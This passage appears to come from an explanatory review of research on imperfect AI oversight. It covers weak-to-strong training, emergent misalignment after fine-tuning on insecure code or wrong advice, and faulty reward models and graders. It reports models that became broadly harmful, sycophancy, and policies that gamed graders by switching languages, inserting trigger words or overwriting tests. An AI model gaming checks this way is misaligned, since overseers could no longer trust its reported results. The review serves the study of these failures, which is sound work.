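Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a trust function, to predict whether the supervisor's answer was correct. The network uses the supervisor's internal state rather than its stated confidence. Training the network required correct labels, but for general knowledge and mathematics these came from a different dataset in the same format. The researchers then trained the student on the answers the network scored highest. The table compares this with training on the same number of correct labels or unfiltered weak labels. OLMo2 and Qwen3 are families of open models,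 and the numbers after their names give their size in billions of weights.

| Task | Supervisor → student | No fine-tuning | Unfiltered weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2, 1 → 13 | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3, 0.6 → 14 | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3, 1.7 → 8 | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
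| Chess puzzles | OLMo2, 1 → 13 | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 0.6 → 14 | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Filtering the labels brought several students very close to the results of training on correct labels, but the OLMo2 chess student remained 13 points behind. In mathematics, about 31% of the filtered labels from the smallest Qwen3 supervisor were still wrong, and training on unfiltered labels worked almost as well as training on filtered ones.

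The Qwen3 chess student did better with filtered weak labels than with correct ones. About 95% of its filtered labels matched the dataset's answers. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the rest with the dataset's answers, the student's accuracy fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. A chess engine rated many of the moves that didn't match as better than the dataset's. But most of the gain came from which puzzles the filter kept, since the relabelled set still beat an ordinary sample with correct labels. The filter favoured easier puzzles, though that alone didn't explain the gain for the larger students. Training a chain of progressively larger models in this way raised the final accuracy to 48.2%.

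A trust function can catch patterned errors as well as random ones, as long as the supervisor's internal state differs when it is wrong. However, it worked less well when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it from one task format to another, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also can't be used directly on human overseers, because nobody can read their internal states in this way.

Another option is to use the supervisor's labels only when the student needs them. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used a separate dataset with known answers to train a student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability was above 80%, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise it trained on the supervisor's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The PGR figures below are for a 14-billion-weight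 student supervised by GPT-2.

| Training method | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Common-sense reading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Selective use of weak labels | 65% | 15% | 35% |

The confidence loss made the student worse than its supervisor on the yes-or-no reading questions, presumably because it reinforced the student's own mistakes. With a better supervisor, the confidence loss raised the PGR on those questions from 18% to 33%, and selective training raised it to 41%. Checking whether the student can answer a question seems safer than relying on its answers to every question, but even selective training closed less than half of the gap on two of the three tasks when GPT-2 was the supervisor.

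Supervisors may also have to label material unlike anything they learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with blur, noise and other damage. For 11 of the 19 types of damage, the student was less accurate than its supervisor.

Their remedy is to combine several supervisors and learn how much weight to give each. The student first trains only on items that all the supervisors label alike. Training then adjusts both the student and the supervisors' weights to bring the student's predictions closer to the combined labels, and vice versa. On three collections of images from unfamiliar places or periods, the average PGR was 1.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 2.8% with the confidence loss, 10.4% with three equally weighted supervisors and 16.1% with learned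 weights. The most accurate supervisor usually received the highest weight, although the method used no correct labels to set the weights. The weighting probably works because a pretrained student can fit accurate labels more easily than inaccurate ones.

These supervisors mostly differed only in their random starting weights, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the diversity of human annotators. Like a majority vote, the method can't catch a mistake that all the supervisors share.

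*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looks for warning signs of such failures in models trained on judgements about helpful and harmless responses. The most worrying failures are the strong model's confident errors on questions in the weak model's blind spots. Across four training methods, variance in the strong model's predictions was a more useful warning sign than how closely its errors followed the weak model's. But variance, like comparisons between image classifiers, may miss a patterned error that the strong model has learned thoroughly.

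## Language models fine-tuned on wrong answers that change their behaviour elsewhere

Students trained by weak supervisors made their supervisors' mistakes on new questions of the same kind. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found that training on wrong answers can also change what a model does in different situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every answer had a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and that the answer didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie about facts when asked about subjects other than programming. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

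Betley and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. On eight questions, 20% of answers were misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues had picked those eight because the answers were interesting, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The rate rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

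A control model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Another control model was trained on the same insecure code as in the main experiment, but with users asking for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. That model gave almost no misaligned answers either, so the flaws alone can't explain the misalignment in the main experiment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the apparent intention made the difference, since giving someone flawed code without a warning looks malicious, unlike supplying it for a class.

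These spread errors are unusual because they appear outside the task the model was trained on. If an overseer never carries, testing the model on new sums with a carry reveals the problem, but no test of coding ability would have revealed that this model had started praising Nazis.

### Other wrong answers and other models

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to eight more fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct answers did not. For example, after training on wrong car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone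 who needed money quickly.

Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This may be partly because the grading excluded absurd answers, which were more common after training on obvious errors. A version of GPT-4o that never had safety training was about equally susceptible, so the effect isn't just the loss of that training.

Fine-tuning on answers that aren't wrong can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on statements of unpopular taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some misalignment, whereas training on popular tastes did not.

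Attempts to reproduce the original result have had mixed success. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, became broadly misaligned in both of their training runs. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights.

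Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. The models differed enormously, and one of the newest, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method adjusted only some parts of its unusual architecture.

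Some models also gave misaligned answers after training on the control data, in which the requests for insecure code were legitimate. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the control data. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the control data seemed fine on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

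### When only some of the answers are wrong

An overseer who makes mistakes still gets many answers right, so the most relevant experiments mix correct and incorrect answers. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share that were wrong. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code answers were insecure, while 25% subtly wrong answers were enough in the health advice data.

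In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of right and wrong answers about coding, finance, health and law, with 10% to 90% of the answers correct. In finance, health and law, misalignment became noticeable only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong, and the coding mixtures caused none. These alignment results don't support the paper's concluding warning that even 10% wrong data makes a model much less safe.

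The two studies' results on health advice differ, perhaps partly because of how they sampled answers. Ouyang and colleagues recorded only each model's most likely answer, so they could have missed occasional misaligned ones. In any case, the share of wrong training answers needed to make a model misaligned varied with the subject and the test.

Other researchers mixed the wrong answers with ordinary conversation instead of correct answers to the same kind of question. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six small models trained on equal parts bad advice and ordinary conversation. Only one showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

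Dubiński and colleagues found that such dilution can hide misalignment without removing it. They mixed insecure code with helpful chat in various proportions, then asked the model the usual eight questions, both without special instructions and with an instruction to format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Ordinary prompt | Python-string prompt |
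|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even models fine-tuned on data with 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers to the Python-string prompt. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. When the prompt looked like code, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on many subjects.

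The same thing happened when the errors followed a pattern. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

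In both experiments, the correct examples covered different topics from the wrong ones. The chat contained no secure code to contradict the insecure code, and there were no safe fish recipes. The linear example was similar when every striped cat had the wrong label. Wang and colleagues' mixtures are closer to an overseer who gets some coding questions right and others wrong.

### Why a narrow lesson becomes a general trait

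The leading explanation is that a model can fit the bad examples more easily by strengthening a general trait than by learning a narrow rule. Models are pretrained on text by reckless, sarcastic and malicious people, so they already have some internal representation of such characters. Strengthening one of these representations makes a model more likely to write insecure code and to say other things that such a character would say.

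A linear model with invented numbers shows how much this can save. Suppose that fine-tuning has to raise the score for a reckless answer by 1 on every coding request, and that it finds the smallest sum of squared weight changes that does so. The model has a general feature of strength 5, which is active whatever the subject, and a narrow feature of strength 1, which is active only for coding requests. If *u* and *v* are the changes to their weights, then

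5u + v = 1

The solution with the smallest sum of squares is u = 5/26 and v = 1/26. The general feature supplies 25/26 of the increase, so the score for a reckless answer also rises by 0.96 on every other subject. A purely narrow solution, with u = 0 and v = 1, has a sum of squares 26 times as large.

If the training set also includes ordinary chat, and scores on chat must stay the same, then *u* has to be zero and the narrow feature alone must produce the trained behaviour. The model then behaves well in conversation but recklessly when given code, much like the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixtures.

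#### Features that control the trait

Wang and colleagues looked for such a trait inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They proceeded as follows:

1. Measure how much each feature's activity rose after training on wrong answers, and keep the 1,000 candidates that stood out.
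2. Add each candidate to the original model's internal state and see whether its answers become misaligned.
3. Subtract the most effective ones from the misaligned models and see whether their answers improve.

Ten features passed these tests. The strongest responded most to passages in which morally dubious characters speak, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others responded to sarcasm. When only 5% of the training answers were wrong, the toxic persona feature was already more active, but the model still gave no misaligned answers in the usual tests. An overseer who looks only at a model's answers could therefore miss an internal change.

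*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature in a normal model caused as many as 62% of its answers to be misaligned. When the researchers searched a collection of web documents for the likely sources of these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

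Bad advice in a prompt can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere, without any fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model read eight pieces of bad financial or sports advice before answering unrelated questions. The advice mattered mainly when it seemed to show what kind of assistant was speaking. About a third of the scored answers were misaligned when the prompt presented the advice as the assistant's own earlier answers, compared with 1% or less when it presented the same text as documents.

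#### Forcing the narrow solution

If the broad trait is merely easier to learn, it should be possible to make a model learn the narrow behaviour alone. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad misalignment. In Dubiński and colleagues' summary of the result, the two correspond to different directions in a model's internal state, and fine-tuning produces the broad one by default.

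Nadaf tried removing the trait. Before any training on bad data, Nadaf gave a model the same answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its internal state differed. The differences overlapped strongly across four unrelated fields. Blocking the directions of these differences throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. However, with the trait blocked, the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour.

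Schreiber and Goldstein had more success with stopping training early. In the open models that became misaligned after training on insecure code, the coding behaviour came first. The models had learned 93% of it, on average, by the last checkpoint before broad misalignment became significant. This fits poorly with the explanation that broad misalignment is easier to learn, since an easier solution should appear early. With medical advice, misalignment appeared early, and stopping before it appeared always meant losing more than a tenth of what the model was supposed to learn.

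#### The case against a single persona

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model turns into a generally evil character. They measured how far each test question was from the training questions in the original model's internal state. The closer a question was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. That correlation was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, in the layer where the relationship was strongest, so distance would predict the harmfulness of a single answer less well. When Li and colleagues instead told the original models to be evil, the harmfulness of their answers did not consistently decline with distance.

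The format of the training data also mattered. Rewriting bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average. The misaligned models also did not all share one internal direction for misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

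These results rule out a single persona that switches on everywhere, but not a trait that grows stronger the more a question resembles the bad examples. Such a trait would also explain why coding cues brought out misalignment in Dubiński and colleagues' models. Domingues and colleagues consider the cause unresolved, because researchers have tested each explanation on different data and models.

### Giving the model a reason for the bad examples

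Betley and colleagues' control suggests that changing what the bad examples imply about the assistant could reduce the spread of bad behaviour. Tan and colleagues put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every training example and removed it after training. They call this *inoculation prompting*. The instruction already makes bad answers more likely, so training doesn't have to change the model's general behaviour as much. In the linear example, the instruction would supply part of the required increase of 1, leaving less for *u* and *v* to supply.

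The method can suppress one learned trait without removing another. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on correct maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals.

The instruction about being evil greatly reduced misalignment from insecure code, unpopular tastes and examples of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Schreiber and Goldstein report that the misalignment rate in GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model, fell from about 20% to about 3%. The instruction's meaning mattered, since one that described the assistant's code as often having "a subtle error of some sort" worked, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention errors failed.

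This could be useful to an overseer who suspects mistakes but can't find them. In another of Tan and colleagues' experiments, half of the 12,000 coding answers were insecure, and an unusual string of characters marked the requests that led to them. Adding the same instruction to all 12,000 examples prevented most of the misalignment, even when the instruction mentioned only "an unusual token" and not the string itself. The researchers still had to know that the bad behaviour depended on a signal of this kind.

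The models inoculated with the instruction about being evil still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. The instruction had stopped the mistake from spreading to other subjects but not to new coding requests. An instruction probably has to describe the mistake itself to suppress it, as the one about Spanish did.

Inoculated models can also become misaligned again when a prompt resembles the training instruction, and sometimes when it doesn't. When Dubiński and colleagues told models inoculated against insecure code to be truth-seeking or honest, the models gave some misaligned answers. They also trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that described this behaviour. When they used the instruction again in testing, 21.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1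 had written them itself. Training on written-out reasoning as well as answers lowered the rate in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that inoculation reduced misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards for its own outputs.

Later training on good examples has similar limits. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to restore normal answers in a model trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly quick recoveries but traced them largely to differences in the length of the training answers. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, it passed the usual tests, but 0.41% of its answers to the Python-string prompt were still misaligned.

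### Whether honest mistakes would do the same

In most of these datasets, the wrong answers share an obvious trait, such as recklessness, and they usually make up the whole training set or the whole of one subject in it. An honest overseer who occasionally misreads a question gets only some answers wrong, and those errors share no such trait. If models change character because that is easier than storing each wrong answer separately, they would have to store the overseer's errors separately or ignore them, because no single change in character would make those errors much more likely.

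The experiments that mixed wrong answers with correct ones on the same subject are also mildly reassuring. Wei and colleagues' photo labellers had an 18% error rate, which would be below the levels at which Wang and colleagues or Ouyang and colleagues saw misaligned answers in such mixtures. But the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the answers were wrong, and both groups tested only a few subjects.

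Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people. The model became broadly misaligned only when training had made its answers slightly incoherent, or when the starting model was already slightly misaligned. Text written by people is closer to real feedback than deliberately wrong answers written by a language model, but the researchers did not choose this text for its mistakes.

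Wrong mathematics is perhaps the best substitute for honest mistakes, because a wrong sum doesn't suggest ill will. Wang and colleagues found that training on it made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. When Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on it, the models gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions, but their scores on a test of deception worsened by 31% of the room left on the scale. That test compares answers with a reference, so some of the change could reflect lost knowledge rather than dishonesty.

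The more worrying case is an honest overseer with a consistent bias, who may, for example, prefer answers that flatter or agree with them. When Domingues and colleagues trained their models on such sycophantic answers, an average of 17% of the models' answers to the eight unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 18% after training on incorrect financial advice.

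## Reward models and automatic graders that make mistakes

Fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers, including any the overseer got wrong. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own outputs, and the overseer's mistakes make some of those scores wrong. When there is no answer key, as with advice or summaries, the scores usually come from a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of outputs. The model being trained, called the *policy*, learns to produce outputs that score highly.

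### What flipped preferences do to the scores

The standard way to relate scores to people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, then

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. If people prefer A 90% of the time, the best-fitting difference between the scores is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Now suppose raters press the wrong button at random in some share of comparisons.

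| Choices flipped at random | A's recorded share of wins | Fitted difference, r_A − r_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Random flips shrink the difference, but A is still chosen more often as long as fewer than half the choices are flipped. With enough comparisons, the reward model still ranks the outputs correctly.

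A shared bias has a different effect. Suppose that raters choose the more flattering of two equally good answers 70% of the time. The reward model then learns to add ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to the score of any flattering answer. That is enough to rank a flattering answer above a plain one that unbiased raters would prefer 65% of the time.

### Why a policy finds the mistakes

A memorized error in a classifier affects only one item, but an isolated mistake in a reward model can do much more harm, because training pushes the policy towards outputs that score highly, even when those scores are wrong.

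Suppose 1,000 candidate outputs have true qualities of 1, 2, 3, ..., 1,000. The reward model scores all but one of them correctly. The table gives the average true quality of the output chosen.

| How the output is chosen | No mistake | Worst output gets the top score | Best output gets the bottom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 500.5 | 500.5 | 500.5 |
| By highest score | 1,000 | 1 | 999 |

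Choosing the output with the highest score would select the overrated one every time, compared with once in a thousand times for a random choice. Underrating an output does almost no harm, because the next best is nearly as good.

The more outputs a search samples, the more likely it is that at least one of them is overrated. If the reward model badly overrates one output in 1,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one is 0.1% in a single try, 9.5% in 100 tries and 63% in 1,000.

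Training can reinforce an overrated output only after the policy produces it, so a scoring mistake about one exact wording may never affect the policy. The policy is much more likely to encounter a mistake that covers many outputs, such as a bonus for flattery. Once it does, training makes those outputs more common.

### When more optimization makes outputs worse

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case from 2017 in which people evaluated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rewarded the hand.

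In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write summaries that scored well on a reward model. People liked the summaries more after a little of this training but less after a lot of it, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Researchers call this decline *overoptimization*.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence, K, which compares the probabilities that the two give to outputs. Picking the best of N outputs has a K of about ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for 1,000 outputs. For this method, they fitted the gain in true quality with

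gain = d(α − βd), where d = √K

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when K is 6.25 and falls to zero when K is 25.

More preference data should allow more optimization before quality declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified case in which the true qualities of outputs are independent and normally distributed:

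gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality, M is the number of comparisons and *p* is the chance that a given output is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization cannot raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues also ran an experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true quality reached grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that 500-fold range. The pattern persisted when they added noise that made 33.6% of the labels contradict the gold model. These flips were random, though more common between outputs of similar quality, so the experiment doesn't test a shared bias. They also used the gold scores to find each peak, which an overseer without a perfect judge couldn't do.

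Larger models may help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger policies and larger reward models were both associated with higher peak quality. But it compared only 16 configurations, and the same learned evaluator both selected the versions to compare and measured their quality.

### Graders that err at random

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic grader, or verifier, which compares an answer with a key or runs a program on tests. The policy typically writes several answers to each problem, and the grader gives each one a 1 or a 0. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

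advantage = (answer's score − average score for that problem) / standard deviation of those scores

A grader can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two rates in one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If a grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, right answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is called J. According to one theory, if J is above zero, random mistakes only slow learning. If J is zero, the policy learns nothing, and if J is below zero, it learns to give wrong answers.

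To test this, they trained a three-billion-parameter language model on Python problems and randomly flipped the grader's verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | New problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
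| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results change direction close to where the theory predicts. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unclear whether the runs with noisy graders would have caught up with the clean one.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly wrong answers disappear late in training, but their late-training rates favour a grader with no false negatives. The start of training explains the result better. In their theory, the speed of learning is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the scores, so when 87% of answers are wrong, early learning is more than twice as fast with a grader that has no false positives. That grader gives few rewards, but all of them go to right answers, whereas most rewards from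 the grader with no false negatives go to wrong ones.

Some policies tolerate even more noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which makes J only 0.2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard test, compared with 75.85% without flips. The survey also reports that Llama-3.1-8B, another open model, collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, although J was higher, at 0.4.

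The effect of grading errors also depends on which verdicts are flipped together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems. In one condition, they sometimes reversed the verdicts on all the answers to a problem. This reverses every advantage for that problem, so reversals 10% of the time leave the average training signal at 80% of the original. With reversals up to 20% of the time, Qwen3 8B's average score on new problems stayed within one percentage point of its score with a perfect grader, though the uncertainty was larger than one point. When they instead flipped 10% of verdicts on individual answers or tests, the models' best scores were 3 to 5 points lower. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

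Plesner and colleagues redrew the random errors each time a problem came up, so a problem with reversed verdicts in one round usually had correct ones in the next. But real graders tend to repeat their mistakes. When a language model judged whether the programs would pass their tests, Qwen3 8B's best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

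### Mistakes a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and patterned mistakes directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a perfect grader, both models improved from about 20% to 90% correct. The researchers then gave the grader one fault at a time.

| Grader's fault | Result |
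|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, as the policy first abandons the format |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
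| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to almost zero |

The policies avoided the false negatives and still learned to add. When the grader rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. False positives were worse because the policy could get full marks for wrong answers. With the grader that accepted near misses, almost every wrong answer was passing by about step 50, which left the policy little to learn from.

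"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because each tended to appear with a different way of answering. A policy that began with "Certainly" usually worked through the sum properly. When it used "python", it wrote code and made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. Egashira and colleagues measured this association as conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to outputs containing a particular phrase. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if its conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

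The grader's initial error rate therefore did not predict the outcome well. In one test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the grader accepted, so it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. The grader made fewer mistakes on the policy's initial answers, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided fault probably teaches the policy to guess too high or too low.

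These faults are artificial, but real graders have similar ones. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in unexpected forms, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Language models acting as judges more often accept wrong answers, and some have approved a response consisting only of a colon. When a policy was trained against a judge easily swayed by phrases that introduce reasoning, 94% of its outputs became just "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

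Some real false positives do no such damage. Some wrong programs passed the tests for a popular set of programming problems, which inflated the policy's training scores but did not affect its accuracy on new problems. These false positives didn't become more common over 800 training steps, apparently because the policy had no general way to trigger them.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can teach a policy where to find flaws in its grader. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded its programs. Six models first trained on worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Two of the eight models trained without the worked solutions also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off. There were too few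 models to show that the examples of cheating made cheating more likely, but those examples may have made its effects worse. Training on bad examples can also change a model's behaviour more broadly, as with the insecure code.

Occasionally using a perfect grader can limit the harm. Egashira and colleagues found that using one at every tenth step prevented most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required using one at every other step. The policy usually kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

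Repairing a judge's known faults also helps. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, retraining judges on the phrases they had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found other phrases that the retrained judges accepted 9–31% of the time.

### Wrong answer keys and strong base models

A grader can work perfectly and still give wrong verdicts if its answer key is wrong. Several studies had suggested that models can learn mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked one set of these supposedly wrong keys and found that many of the answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the checking software had sometimes failed to recognize equivalent forms of the same answer.

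Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the items for this reason and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. The model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of mathematics tests than when it trained on correct keys, and no better than when it was rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. When half the keys were wrong, none of five other training methods, including some designed to correct for noise, outperformed the basic method.

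These keys were an especially harmful kind of patterned error because they came from the model's own wrong answers. The model could easily produce the answers the grader rewarded, and it received 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones. Zhu and Kang also tested human mistakes. They checked 600 examples in which annotators had translated questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

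Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics test when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. This is surprising because random rewards have a J of zero, so the theory predicts no learning. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations:

- **Existing habits.** The training method limits how far each step can change the policy. This limit may strengthen whatever the policy already tends to do, and Qwen tends to reason in a code-like style that suits these problems.
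- **Memorized tests.** Given the first 60% of a test problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new test that Qwen could not have memorized, only correct rewards produced stable gains.
- **General strength.** Some stronger models outside the Qwen family also improve with random rewards, and one study calculated that the limit on each step has too small an effect to explain this.

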